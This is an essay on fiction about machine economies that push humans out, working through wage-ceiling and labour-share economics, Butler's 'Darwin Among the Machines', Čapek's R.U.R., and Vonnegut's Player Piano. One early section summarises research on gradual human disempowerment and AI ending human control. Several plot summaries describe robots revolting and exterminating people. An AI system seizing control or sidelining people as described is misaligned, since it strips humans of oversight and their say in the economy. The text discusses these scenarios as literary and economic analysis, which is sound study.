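# Fiction about automated economies that exclude or outgrow humans

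## The four roles people can lose in an economy

Since the 1920s, playwrights, novelists and short-story writers have imagined economies that run on machines and need people less and less. In some of these stories, machines do the factory work while human engineers still run the country. In others, software gives the orders, or robots go on trading after the last human has died. Here, a machine economy means one in which machines or software do most of the producing, and possibly the managing, owning and buying too.

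The stories differ in what people lose, the order in which they lose it, and whether anyone intends the loss. Comparing them requires a few ideas from ordinary economics.

### The circular flow of income

Economists often describe an economy as a loop, which they call the circular flow of income. Firms pay wages and profits to households, households spend the money on what firms make, and firms use the revenue to pay wages and profits again.

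On a hypothetical island, one firm has 100 workers and 10 owners. Each week it sells $100,000 of goods. It pays each worker $600, or $60,000 in total, and the remaining $40,000 goes to the owners as profit. If all 110 people spend everything they receive, the firm sells another $100,000 of goods the following week and the cycle repeats.

Now suppose the firm installs machines that do the work of 50 of the workers and, for simplicity, that the machines cost nothing to buy or run. The wage bill falls to $30,000 and profit rises to $70,000. Income on the island is still $100,000, but 50 people get none of it. What happens next depends on what the owners do with their extra $30,000. If they spend it all, the firm's sales hold up, though it will probably make less bread and more luxury goods. If they spend half and keep the rest as cash, sales drop to $85,000 and the firm has a reason to cut back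 further. Money the owners invest still gets spent, because it goes toward building something. A government could also tax the owners and give the money to the 50 people without work.

### Worker, manager, owner, buyer

People take part in an economy in four roles. A worker sells time and skill for a wage. A manager decides what gets made, how, and who does which part. An owner has a legal claim on a firm's property and profits, and can normally replace its managers. A buyer's spending determines which goods are worth making. One person can hold all four roles, such as a woman who owns and runs a café, works behind the counter and buys her own groceries.

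People can also lose one role while keeping others. The 50 islanders first lose their role as workers, and unless someone gives them money, they soon stop being buyers too. When a program starts giving a warehouse worker instructions, the worker keeps the job and the pay, but the supervisor loses a role. Ownership is the hardest of the four roles to picture people losing, since machines cannot hold property. But the law already treats a company as a legal person, which can own things and make contracts, and software could in principle run a company with no human making its decisions.

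Each role gives people some influence as well as some income. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how people might slowly lose control of the systems they live in, uses the example of a cup of coffee. Someone in a rich country can reliably buy one because farmers, hauliers and baristas, mostly looking after their own interests, keep the supply going. The customer can pay mainly because they also do useful work. The paper puts household spending at about 70% of US GDP. People also use their roles deliberately when they strike, boycott firms, or refuse to work for an industry they dislike. A strike has little effect once the employer has a machine that does the same job, and a boycott by people with no money has even less.

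### The labour share and the wage ceiling

The labour share is the part of national income paid as wages. On the island it was 60% before the machines arrived and 30% afterwards. The starting figure is realistic, since Kulveit and colleagues estimate that the US labour share has been around 60% for over a century. When the labour share falls, a larger part of national income reaches people through ownership or the state, if it reaches them at all. Workers are not necessarily poorer, because 30% of a large income can be more than 60% of a small one.

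How much an employer will pay for work that a machine can also do has an upper limit, the wage ceiling:

wage ≤ machine cost per unit × units a person makes per hour

If a machine sews shirts at 50 cents each, all costs included, and a person sews 20 an hour, an employer watching costs won't pay that person more than $10 an hour. If the machine's cost falls to 10 cents a shirt, the ceiling falls to $2, even though the person sews as well as before. Doubling the person's speed would raise it only to $4. Pay can be well below the ceiling when many people want the same job, and the ceiling doesn't apply to work that no machine can do.

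In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo works out what this ceiling implies if machines can do everything. He assumes that the supply of computing power ("compute") grows without limit and that we have artificial general intelligence, which he defines as knowing how to turn compute into any kind of work people now do. Some work is a bottleneck because growth stalls without more of it (his examples include food, energy and logistics). Other work, such as the arts or hospitality, is supplementary because the economy can grow while the amount of it stays fixed. In his model, machines eventually do all of the bottleneck work, alone or alongside people, and people still do some of the supplementary work.

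Pay then follows the wage ceiling, with compute as the machine cost. People who work alongside machines on the same tasks earn what it would cost to have the computers do their part. People in the work left to humans earn less than that, since at a higher wage it would pay to automate them. Restrepo gets an upper bound on the labour share from this:

labour share ≤ H / (Q + H)

Here Q is the economy's total compute and H is the compute it would take to replicate everybody's work. H is fixed as long as the population is, while Q keeps growing, so labour's share of income falls towards zero and most income goes to whoever owns the computers.

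He estimates the world's present computing capacity at about 10²¹ operations per second, the long-run maximum at perhaps 10⁵⁴, and the capacity of a human brain at between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸. Even at the bottom of that range, eight billion brains come to nearly 10²⁵, so compute would have to grow roughly ten-thousandfold to match people on this measure. That is probably too reassuring, because software can do a bookkeeper's work without replicating a bookkeeper's brain. For any job where software needs far fewer operations than a brain does, the ceiling comes down much earlier.

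Restrepo argues that total wages would be at least as high as before, because any group of workers could in principle keep producing in the old way, and the market has to pay them at least what they could make by doing so. He assumes that compute and human skill are the only scarce inputs. If workers also need land or energy, they have to compete with the machines for those inputs, and Restrepo concedes that the proof then fails, though he expects the damage to be limited because AI would help expand the supply of both.

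*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), a reply to his chapter, questions whether the labour share has to reach zero. Moravec's paradox is that things people find effortless, such as walking or picking up a cup, can take enormous amounts of computing, while mathematics takes fairly little. If automating some essential physical work takes enough computing, people keep doing that work for a long time and keep a positive share of income. The share stays positive indefinitely only if the work is impossible to automate or the supply of compute stops growing, and Restrepo assumes that neither is true. The disagreement is therefore about his premises, mostly those concerning robots.

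### Exclusion with and without intent

Machines might deliberately push people out of an economy by revolting, or a small group of owners might do it by deciding to stop supporting everyone they no longer need. Both are common in fiction, partly because a plot needs characters who act.

People can also lose the role of decision-maker without anyone intending it. Suppose one firm has a person check every decision and its rival lets software decide. If the software is good enough, the rival is faster and cheaper, and the first firm either copies it or loses its customers. Every manager in the industry can make a sensible choice and the industry can still end up with almost no human managers. Kulveit and colleagues think, more generally, that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well because they have always needed human workers and human decisions, and that this protection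 weakens as the need goes away. Their scenario requires no "coordinated power-seeking" by the machines.

They distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people live comfortably on investments or state payments, but the economy increasingly serves purposes other than theirs and they have less say in it. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people struggle to afford necessities even though economic statistics show their country as rich.

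According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could end human life or human control, people might remain numerous and prosperous but lose all real influence over where civilisation goes, simply because they handed decision after decision to systems that seemed more capable or more reliable. This counts as permanent disempowerment only if people have lost that influence and have no realistic means of getting it back. Under this definition, being well fed does not make people any less excluded.

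All of this is reasoning from incentives. No economy has ever run without human workers, so there is no case to check it against.

### Samuel Butler's machines

The idea that people might lose their place without anyone attacking them is older than the twentieth-century stories. The English writer Samuel Butler spent four years in New Zealand as a young man. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thinking about machines and evolution, he got hold of Charles Darwin's recently published *On the Origin of Species* shortly after arriving. On 13 June 1863 *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper, printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, signed "Cellarius".

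Butler treats machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever as animals descend from simpler ones. In place of natural selection, people build more of the machines that serve them well and drop the rest. He points to the watch, a small and refined descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. Since people keep making machines more powerful and more self-regulating, he concludes that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

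Butler expects people to be domesticated. They will be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and will probably live better than they do now. The machines will treat people kindly because they need people to feed them, repair them and above all build new ones. Of the four roles, Butler's humans keep only work, and they have plenty of it, whereas most later writers make work the first role people lose. The kindness lasts only as long as the machines need people, and Butler sees that this need could end. He writes that machines might one day reproduce without help, because it is in people's interest to make them able to. Kulveit and colleagues make an argument with the same structure 162 years later.

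Butler ends the letter by urging readers to destroy every machine at once, and adds that if this is impossible, the enslavement has already happened. It is hard to judge how seriously to take this, since a few paragraphs earlier he claims that eating animals has made them happier on the whole.

Butler later recalled that this letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon* (1872), his satirical novel about an imaginary country. The narrator discovers that the inhabitants wrecked most of their machinery centuries earlier, after a scholar's treatise persuaded them that machines would come to rule them. Long extracts from the treatise make up the chapters called "The Book of the Machines".

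The treatise explains the mechanism better than the letter does. Animals improve by competing with one another, but machines cannot compete on their own behalf, so people do it for them. Manufacturers who adopt better machines and scrap worse ones prosper, while those who refuse lose out to competitors and may be ruined. Machines therefore advance because people profit from serving them, without any machine having to want anything. In the scholar's words, "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He also answers the comforting thought that machines cannot breed without human help by pointing out that red clover cannot breed without the bumblebee, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system.

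A second Erewhonian writer in Butler's novel disagrees, arguing that machines are extra limbs worn outside the body and that a man with a spade has a longer forearm. On this view, better machines make people more capable and there is no rival race to fear. The Erewhonians side with the first writer and smash the machines. People who call AI a tool today take roughly the second writer's position, which holds up as long as a person is still using the tool.

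### The main works

In order of date, with the role that people lose first in each (a matter of interpretation in one or two cases):

- 1920: *R.U.R.*, a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Workers, when a company starts to mass-produce artificial people and sell them as cheap labour.
- 1952: *Player Piano*, a novel by Kurt Vonnegut. Workers, while a small class of engineers and managers keep their jobs.
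- 1955: "Autofac", a short story by Philip K. Dick. Managers, because automatic factories go on supplying the survivors of a war and will not hand over control.
- 2003: *Manna*, a novella by Marshall Brain. Managers, beginning with those of a fast-food restaurant, where software tells the staff what to do.
- 2005: *Accelerando*, a novel by Charles Stross. No single role, since the system that replaces markets, Economics 2.0, is one that unmodified humans cannot take part in at all.
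- 2006: *Daemon*, a novel by Daniel Suarez. Managers, as a dead game designer's program hires people and takes over firms.
- 2008: *Saturn's Children*, also by Stross. All four together, because humanity has died out and its robots carry on the economy.

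## Robots sold as cheap labour: Čapek's R.U.R.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* opened in January 1921 and had been translated into thirty languages by 1923. It gave English the word "robot", which Čapek's brother Josef had suggested and which comes from the Czech for forced labour. The title stands for Rossum's Universal Robots, a company that manufactures artificial people on a remote island and ships them to customers around the world. The first act is largely a sales pitch for the Robots. By the end of the play they have killed every human being except one, and most of the disaster follows from how well they sold.

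### The product and its price

In Paul Selver and Nigel Playfair's English version of Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), Helena Glory arrives at the factory to campaign for the Robots' freedom, and the managers explain the business to her. Harry Domin, the general manager, asks her what sort of worker is best from a practical point of view. She suggests an honest and hard-working one. Domin says the best is the cheapest, "the one whose requirements are the smallest".

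An engineer called Rossum designed the Robot using a recipe for artificial living matter, leaving out everything about a person that doesn't help with work, such as feeling happy or playing the piano. The Robots are strong, have excellent memories and want nothing. When Helena says they should earn wages, Hallemeier, who runs their training, asks what they would buy, since they don't care whether they eat pineapples or straw. Robots therefore replace human workers without becoming customers.

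At this stage six men still run the company, human shareholders own it, and human customers place the orders. All the staff below the managers are Robots, from the bricklayers to the clerks. The Robots also do the cooking, but they have no sense of taste, so the managers make Helena's lunch themselves.

Busman, the business manager, supplies most of the figures, with some help from Domin and from Fabry, the chief engineer:

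- A Robot sells for $150, clothes included. Fifteen years earlier it cost $10,000.
- It costs three-quarters of a cent an hour to use, "food and all".
- It replaces two and a half workmen.
- The best grade lasts about twenty years.
- Bread in Europe now costs two cents a pound, and prices in general are a third of what they were.

The MIT Press Reader's *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* takes the "two and a half" as a criticism of the efficiency movement, which emerged shortly before the First World War and judged people by their output. The other numbers vary a little between translations. According to the literary journal Blackbird (2022), the general view is that the English editions adapted the play rather freely. In David Wyllie's fuller translation of Čapek's *R.U.R.*, a Robot costs $120. Both versions have the same hourly cost and replacement rate, which are all that the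 wage ceiling depends on.

### The wage ceiling on Busman's figures

To put these figures into the wage ceiling, let one unit be whatever a workman produces in an hour. A Robot then makes two and a half units an hour, at a cost of 0.75 cents:

machine cost per unit = 0.75 ÷ 2.5 = 0.3 cents

wage ≤ 0.3 cents × 1 unit per hour = 0.3 cents per hour

A man who accepted this wage and worked ten hours would earn three cents, enough for a pound and a half of bread and nothing else. If he worked twice as fast he could buy three pounds. Nobody can keep a family on that, so in practice employers simply stop hiring people for any job a Robot can do. (Whether wages would have to fall like this in a real automated economy is a separate matter.)

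The ceiling also fell quickly. If a Robot works twelve hours a day, 300 days a year, for twenty years, it works 72,000 hours. At $150, its purchase price comes to about 0.2 cents an hour, which leaves a little over half a cent for food and everything else. At the old price of $10,000, the purchase alone would have come to about 14 cents an hour. With the same running costs, the ceiling fifteen years earlier would have been nearly six cents an hour. It has since dropped by a factor of nearly twenty, even though the workmen are as good as before.

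Busman answers that everything else is getting cheaper too, and bets that prices will fall to a tenth of their current level in five years. This helps a displaced worker only if bread gets cheaper faster than Robots do. If both fall to a tenth of their current price, ten hours' work at the wage ceiling still buys a pound and a half of bread.

The price of bread might well fall more slowly. At two cents, a pound costs as much as two hours and forty minutes of Robot labour. Growing the wheat, milling it and baking the loaf can't take nearly that long, so most of the price must go on other things, such as land, fuel, shipping or profit. Cheaper Robots would do little to reduce the cost of land. Čapek probably never worked this out, but Restrepo concedes that his reassuring result about total wages can fail when land is scarce.

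### From falling prices to extermination

The factories have little choice but to buy Robots. Busman says they will "go pop like chestnuts" if they don't use them to cut their costs. Samuel Butler described the same pressure in *Erewhon*.

Alquist, the company's builder and the only manager who dislikes the enterprise, points out that every worker in the world will be unemployed. Domin agrees at once, but says that in ten years Robots will make so much that goods will have practically no price, poverty will disappear, and people will live only to perfect themselves. Workers would lose their wages when their employers bought Robots, years before bread became free, and Domin never mentions a tax, a pension or any other way for people to eat in the meantime. In Čapek's fuller text, Domin does admit that terrible things may happen first, and says that nobody can avoid them.

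The second act is set ten years later. Helena, now married to Domin, recounts what has happened. Workmen in America rose against the Robots and smashed them, and people gave the Robots firearms to use against the rebels. Governments then turned Robots into soldiers, and many wars followed. Domin calls these "passing troubles".

Week-old newspapers on the island report that Robot soldiers have killed over 700,000 civilians in an occupied territory, and that Robot infantry in Madrid has fired on a crowd, killing or wounding nine thousand. Neither massacre is part of the Robots' revolt. Helena concludes that the soldiers in the occupied territory were obeying their commander and that the crowd in Madrid was rebelling against the government. Governments have always had to reckon with the chance that human soldiers would refuse to fire on a crowd. Buying Robots removes that risk, so unemployed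 citizens, who already can't strike, lose another means of putting pressure on their governments.

Another headline reports a week without a recorded birth anywhere. Dr Gall, the head of research, has no medical explanation and says that people are becoming superfluous. Alquist, in the fuller text, blames a life in which nobody has to work or take care of anyone. This is the least convincing step if one reads the play as economics, because cheap labour gives no obvious reason for births to stop altogether. It works better as an allegory. It also means that humanity would have died out even if the Robots had never rebelled.

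They do rebel, partly because of Helena. She had persuaded Gall to make some of them more like people, hoping they would understand people better. One of these, Radius, announces that he wants to be master over people. Robots in Le Havre found an organisation and print a leaflet ordering Robots everywhere to kill all mankind but spare factories, railways, machinery, mines and raw materials, and insisting that "work must not be stopped". The Robots quickly seize the weapons, telegraphs, railways and ships, which is easier because Robots already serve as sailors and soldiers. They spare only Alquist, because he works with his hands.

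### Busman's defence

While the Robots surround the house, the managers argue about whose fault it is. Gall confesses to altering a few hundred Robots. Busman, who is still doing the company's accounts, dismisses this as unimportant because it is only about one in a million, which would put the total in the hundreds of millions. He blames the number of Robots instead. When Domin takes this as an accusation, Busman denies that the management controls production, saying, "It's the demand that controls the output."

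Gall's earlier account of the market supports him. Universities have been petitioning to restrict production, warning that mankind will otherwise become extinct. The shareholders won't hear of it, governments want more Robots for their armies, and manufacturers everywhere are "ordering Robots like mad". Nobody has demanded that production stop, and Gall thinks people would stone anyone who did, because having Robots do the work is so convenient. None of these groups wants people to disappear, but manufacturers have to match their competitors' costs and governments have to keep up with neighbouring armies.

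But Busman's defence excuses the customers much better than it excuses the company. In a competitive industry, a firm that turned down orders would only lose them to a rival. R.U.R. has no rivals, because the recipe is secret and the only two copies are on the island. A monopolist can cut output whenever it likes, and normally profits from making less than a competitive industry would. The managers could have refused to sell soldiers, or sold fewer Robots at a higher price, and no one else would have filled the gap. The shareholders might have stopped them, since they could presumably have replaced the managers.

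The managers also had aims beyond filling orders. Domin says he never did an hour's work for dividends and wanted to free people from poverty and drudgery. When he believes the worldwide revolt has failed, he plans on his own initiative to open a factory in every country. These factories would make "National Robots" with different colours and languages, so that the Robots would hate one another and never unite.

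The ending depends on both Gall's alterations, which give some Robots a reason to revolt, and about thirty years of sales, which allow the revolt to succeed. Without the alterations, the world would still have had mass unemployment, armies that fire on crowds and no births, so *R.U.R.* is as much about markets as about rebellion.

Some of the play's first English audiences took it this way. The Spectator (1923) reported on a debate about its meaning at a London theatre that June, where G. K. Chesterton and Bernard Shaw were among the speakers. Chesterton took for granted that the play was about industry and capitalism, and spoke of capitalism's "headlong yet casual" rise. He thought that Bright and Cobden, the Victorian champions of free trade, had committed their country to something they didn't understand. In his view, they had not foreseen that the directors of an over-mechanised society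 might have a super-Robot produce just what they liked and starve other people out. Chesterton's directors choose to exclude people, whereas Busman claims that nobody chose anything.

### Why the Robots' economy cannot last

On the island, Robots already do all the manual and clerical work of making more Robots. This comes close to self-replication, in which machines build working copies of themselves from raw materials. The Robots lack only the recipe, which the humans alone have.

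Domin had planned for the managers to sail away with the manuscript of the recipe if the revolt spread to the island. He expected that once the Robots found out that they couldn't make themselves, "they'd be on their knees to us". With the house surrounded, Busman proposes to sell the recipe in exchange for safe passage, and the others agree. But Helena burned both copies that morning. She explains that women had stopped having children because the world had no need of human workers, and that she wanted to put an end to the factory. Gall can't reconstruct the recipe from memory.

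Busman then goes out to the Robots with half a billion in banknotes and cheques, convinced that it can buy anything. He touches the electrified railing and dies, so nobody learns how they would have answered. It is hard to see what they would have done with the money, since the ordinary Robots want nothing it can buy and the altered ones want to be masters. The recipe was the only thing the humans owned that the Robots would have had to trade for.

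The epilogue takes place a year later. The Robots have kept up production in an economy without buyers. They have mined a billion tons of coal and are running nine million spindles day and night, and they have no more room for what they have made. When Alquist asks "For whom?", Radius says they thought it was for future generations.

The Robots are also dying. Eight million have worn out in a year, and within twenty years none will be left. The machines that make new Robots now produce only shapeless lumps. The company made the Robots sterile, and they have killed everyone who understood how to manufacture them. Radius offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula, but Alquist is a builder and never knew it.

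Butler thought machines would treat people well for as long as they needed them. Čapek's Robots need people but kill them anyway, apparently because they don't discover the need until afterwards, so being needed protects people only if those in power know about it. The way out comes from two of the altered Robots, Primus and a female Robot also called Helena, who begin to laugh, be shy and protect each other. They can have children without the manuscript, starting a new family line and perhaps a new mankind.

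### What Čapek said about the play

Čapek thought the critics had paid too much attention to the Robots. *RUR*, a guide to the play on Seton Hill University's website, quotes his reply to Shaw, Chesterton and others in *The Saturday Review*, in which he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He thought almost all the characters were right. In his view, Domin is right that technology frees people from hard labour, Alquist is right that it demoralises them, and Busman is right that only industry can supply what modern people need. He also thought Helena was right to be afraid, and even that the Robots were right to revolt.

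The play supports his view, since each character has a good argument and none can answer the others. Domin sincerely hates poverty. Alquist praises toil and prays for mankind to return to its labours, but he lays bricks by choice and never explains why anyone should want to go back to a ten-hour day.

Twelve years later Čapek was more irritated. After reading about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world, he replied in a newspaper column, which an academic journal later published in translation as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself* (Čapek, 1996). He wrote that his own Robots were products of chemistry and contained no cogwheels. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could arise in them. He had meant the play as a protest against the "mechanical superstition" of the age.

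This makes him an odd founder for a century of stories about machines replacing people, but his objection is mainly about whether a machine could be alive. The economic argument in *R.U.R.* doesn't depend on that, because an employer who compares 0.75 cents an hour with a man's wage has no reason to care whether the cheaper worker is biological or mechanical.

### War with the Newts

Čapek returned to the subject in the novel *War with the Newts* (1936). A sea captain finds a species of large, intelligent newts off an island near Sumatra and gives them knives to use against sharks, and they bring him pearls. After his death a business syndicate breeds the newts and sells them as labour for dams, harbours and other underwater construction. They are cheap and learn quickly. Firms profit by supplying them with tools, food and explosives, and governments arm them to guard the coasts.

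Unlike the Robots, the newts can breed, so people have no recipe to withhold. Their numbers grow until they run out of the shallow water they live in, and their leader, the Chief Salamander, tells humanity by radio that the newts will have to break up the continents to make more coastline. He bears people no particular ill will, but the newts need the land that people live on and have the explosives to take it.

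Governments could in principle stop supplying the newts, and an anonymous pamphleteer in the novel begs them to, but no country will give up its own newts while others keep theirs. In *R.U.R.* a single company could have halted production, which is why Busman's excuse sounds unconvincing, but no one in the novel has that power. In the last chapter the author talks with himself. One voice asks who is still selling the newts explosives and lending them money while the land sinks, and the other replies that all the factories, banks and countries are.

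## A mechanised country that still feeds its people: Vonnegut's Player Piano

Domin, the general manager in *R.U.R.*, promises the world free bread but never says how people will eat until it arrives. Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), imagines a United States that has solved this problem. It takes place ten years after another world war, with much of the story set in Ilium, a factory town in New York State. Engineers and managers live north of the river, near the machines, and almost everyone else lives across the bridge in Homestead. Nobody in Homestead goes hungry, but hardly anybody has anything useful to do, and Vonnegut treats this as a harm that food and housing don't repair.

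### Tapes, tests and EPICAC

During the war the workers went off to fight, and the engineers who stayed behind learned to run the factories almost without them. The workers came home and rioted, and the authorities jailed thousands of people under antisabotage laws.

Paul Proteus, who manages the Ilium Works, helped to make one of the recordings that replaced the machinists. As a young engineer, he visited a machine shop with two others, and the foreman pointed out his best machinist, Rudy Hertz. They attached recording equipment to the controls of Rudy's lathe while he cut a motor shaft. Rudy got a beer out of it and was proud that they had picked him. About thirteen years later, a small loop of tape repeats his movements on fifty lathes at once, and Paul can have them make ten shafts or a thousand. When Paul runs into Rudy in a Homestead saloon, Rudy puts a nickel in an old player piano,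 which plays from a punched paper roll much as the lathes run from his tape, and says you can almost see a ghost sitting there.

EPICAC XIV, a computer in Carlsbad Caverns, determines how many refrigerators, door knobs and all other goods the country will have, and their prices. It also sets the IQ and aptitude levels that separate useful people from useless ones. Lasher, a man in the saloon, tells Paul that six hundred young people in Ilium have just competed for twenty-seven college places. The Works hires only people with graduate degrees.

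People who can't do any job better than a machine, and have no other income, must choose between the Army and the Reconstruction and Reclamation Corps, whose members call themselves the "Reeks and Wrecks". About forty Corpsmen stand around on a bridge while one fills a two-foot hole. Private Hacketts, who has twenty-three years left of a twenty-five-year enlistment, drills with a wooden rifle because soldiers get real guns only overseas.

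Ewing Halyard, a State Department official, explains the country's finances to a foreign visitor, the Shah of Bratpuhr. The government taxes the part of industry's income that once went to labour and pays it to the soldiers and Corpsmen, who spend it on what the factories make. The Shah takes the Corpsmen for slaves, but Halyard insists that they are citizens with free speech and the vote.

### The roles that people keep

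A few people in Homestead still have ordinary jobs, among them bartenders, police, cab drivers and some skilled artisans. The engineers explain this by the wage ceiling, since machines could replace these people but would cost too much. The saloon suggests another reason, which is that customers want a human bartender however cheap the machine is. Paul and his friends once designed a fully mechanised bar, with coin machines, conveyor belts and scientifically comfortable seats. Customers queued for blocks on the first day, but within a week five people made a busy day. A dim Victorian bar with a probably dishonest bartender opened almost next door and has done well ever since.

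Managers keep their titles and salaries but decide very little. Paul waits for headquarters to tell him what to produce. When his colleague Bud Calhoun asks him for a job, Paul says he has no real say in hiring at the Works. Bud used to run the local petroleum terminal, until he invented a gadget that ran it better than he did. The gadget put seventy-two people out of work, including him, and earned him a $500 award. He is obviously a gifted designer, but his aptitude test did not rate him as one, and the personnel machines go by what is on his card.

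Minutes after explaining this, Bud does it again. He notices that three people have each spent six minutes admitting one visitor to the plant. Even at a dollar a visitor, he reckons, this costs the Works about $2,700 a year, and a box with a few buttons and two lights could apply the same rules for less than $100. At ten visitors a day, the box would pay for itself in ten days. It would also take over the biggest part of the job of Paul's secretary, Katharine Finch, whom Bud is courting. He means her no harm, but he can't see an inefficiency without wanting to fix it.

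The novel is less clear about who owns the industries. Halyard says private owners hold them and a committee of business leaders coordinates them to avoid the waste of competition. In *On Player Piano*, Privett reads the same arrangement as state capitalism, in which the state controls the means of production. The novel gives some support to both readings, since nobody in it acts like an independent owner. In either case, the people of Homestead have no claim on the machines except through taxes.

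They still buy things, but EPICAC sets quantities and prices, so their spending no longer decides what is worth making, except in a few places like the saloon. Their votes count for less too, because the President they elect, a handsome former television performer, reads out speeches others wrote while EPICAC and a national board do the planning. This is very nearly what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but have little say.

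Butler's and Čapek's manufacturers adopt machines because their rivals do. Ilium's managers have no rivals and could presumably stop mechanising, but they don't want to. Kroner, Paul's superior, tells him that there is no higher calling than theirs. Lasher thinks that an earlier generation of managers paid advertisers to make big business look like a crusade, and that their successors believe the advertisements.

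### Three industrial revolutions

Paul has written a speech about how the first industrial revolution devalued muscle work and the second devalued routine mental work, such as watching a machine all day and reacting when something goes wrong. Katharine finds the idea fresh, but he tells her it is old stuff and that Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, said it all in the 1940s.

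Katharine then asks whether there might be a third industrial revolution. Paul supposes it has been going on for some time, since computers like EPICAC already devalue human thinking in specialised fields. He hopes he won't live to see the final step.

When he says this, the change has already gone further than he admits. The first EPICAC planned the war down to the number of cigarettes and chocolate bars that would keep up an air force's morale. Running Bud's terminal took judgement, and a gadget now does it. Paul belongs to the class that gained from the first two revolutions, and the third threatens people like him. Vonnegut had reached this idea by 1952, largely by taking Wiener's argument and working out what would happen to the engineers.

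### Vonnegut at General Electric

Vonnegut wrote publicity for General Electric in Schenectady, New York, from 1947 to 1950. He told David Standish where *Player Piano* came from in an interview published in *Playboy* in July 1973. The company had built a computer-operated milling machine to cut rotors for jet engines and gas turbines, which was very expensive to have a machinist do. The men working on the machine expected all sorts of machines to end up run by "little boxes and punched cards". Vonnegut said that letting a clicking box make the decisions "made sense, perfect sense", but he thought it was hard on people who "got their dignity from their jobs".

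He also said that he had cheerfully taken the plot from Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, and that Huxley had taken it from Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*. In another interview, he told Cargas that the book was about Schenectady and seemed a fantasy of the future to critics who had never seen the place.

Rudy's tape also had a counterpart in General Electric's record/playback system at Schenectady, which recorded a machinist's movements and reproduced them. Noble's *Social Choice in Machine Design* dates its invention to 1946–47. Industry instead adopted numerical control, in which programmers describe the shape of a part mathematically and no machinist has to demonstrate anything. According to a history from the reference publisher EBSCO, record/playback multiplied a skilled machinist's value, while numerical control reduced the need for his skills, and this may have helped to turn managers against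 record/playback. Noble's *Forces of Production* makes the stronger claim that equally promising methods lost out because they left skilled workers in control of production. In his account, the US Air Force created the market for numerical control, rather than manufacturers trying to cut costs.

If Noble is right, Vonnegut gave his engineers the technology that was better for machinists. A company that needs to record skilled machinists at work has a reason to keep them and pay them well. Rudy doesn't benefit, because the engineers need him for only one afternoon and the Works keeps the tape.

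### The case against a comfortable uselessness

Paul's wife, Anita, defends the system better than its official spokesmen do. Paul comes home upset because Lasher has told him about a son who failed the tests and must now choose between the Army and the Corps. She asks whether the boy is starving. "Nobody starves," Paul admits. She says the boy has a home and warm clothes, which is all he would have if he were running a stupid machine, swearing at it and going on strike every year. Halyard argues similarly that the average man's standard of living has risen immensely. Paul can't refute either of them, and he reminds himself that the world is free of war and mass starvation.

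Lasher has no son. He is a chaplain in the Corps with a degree in anthropology. He made up the story, and then a worse one in which the boy hangs himself, to see how Paul would react. Before leaving, he adds that some sons do hang themselves. He argues that Americans have learned for generations to value competing, being productive and being useful, and that the engineers have now removed the place where they could do these things. Before the war he used to preach that a person's part in the economy was nothing beside the life of the spirit. His old congregation has since lost its part in the economy and found that what remains is "just about zero".

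Paul points out that the same people complained constantly about their jobs when they had them. Lasher replies that they stopped feeling they mattered before they lost those jobs. Even in the Second World War, many workers didn't understand the machines they ran, and the newspapers credited production to know-how. This explains why the Corps doesn't help. Its members have work, wages and workmates, but everyone can see that filling a hole doesn't take forty men.

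The novel's best evidence comes when Paul's old car breaks down beside a Corps crew. A tall man finds a leaking gasket in the fuel pump, and Paul expects to wait a week for a new one. The man cuts one from the leather sweatband of his hat and has the car running in minutes. Paul offers him ten dollars. He takes five, says it is the first money he has earned in five years, and talks of framing it. The Corps already pays him regularly, so his pleasure must come from having earned the money.

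One might ask why he doesn't open a repair shop. Lasher, still playing the worried father, says that every man who lost his job had the same idea, and that Ilium would end up with one repairman for every broken article. Restrepo's argument that displaced workers could always go on producing in the old way faces a similar difficulty. The people of Homestead could keep busy making refrigerators for one another, but no one would need them to, and everyone would know that the Works made better ones for less.

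A more serious objection is that if people suffer because their culture taught them to worship usefulness, a later culture could teach them something else. Paul half makes this objection himself when he wishes it were a hundred years later and everybody had got used to the change. Vonnegut's answer is Luke Lubbock, an old man of very low IQ who marches in magnificent costumes at the head of one lodge parade after another. When he changes in the saloon between parades, he seems to shrink in his underwear and grow again as he puts on the next uniform. Lasher says that such pageantry soon stops satisfying nearly everyone else.

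I doubt that *Player Piano* shows that losing work is harmful in itself, because the novel's country does much more to its people than take away their work. It publishes everybody's IQ, makes the unemployed register with the police, and puts men in the Army for twenty-five years to drill with wooden guns. Anyone might be miserable under those conditions, with or without a useful job. A fairer test would be a country that sent people money and left them alone, which Vonnegut doesn't show.

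### The uprising and the repairs

Lasher also leads the Ghost Shirt Society, a secret group that plans to overthrow the system. It kidnaps Paul and makes him its figurehead because his family name is well known. The police arrest him, and during his trial the town riots. The crowd goes further than the leaders intended and wrecks every machine it can find, including ones that people need.

Vonnegut answers Anita partly by having well-fed people rebel anyway. The rest of his answer comes after the rebellion is lost and troops have surrounded the town. Paul and his friends find an excited crowd at the railway station around a broken machine that sells an orange drink. Bud Calhoun is repairing it, and the tall man who mended Paul's car, so unhappy before, is happily helping him. Almost nobody in the country could stand the drink, but people are delighted to see something work again because one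 of them has fixed it.

In Ilium, the people who suffered most from automation start rebuilding it almost at once, of their own accord, because building machines is the useful work they enjoy most. Bud had already lost one job to his own invention. The rebuilding supports Lasher's view of what people had lost, but it undermines his revolution. Butler's Erewhonians, by contrast, destroyed their machines and did without them for centuries. The leaders of the Ilium uprising see that automation is coming back and give themselves up.

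### What the novel leaves out

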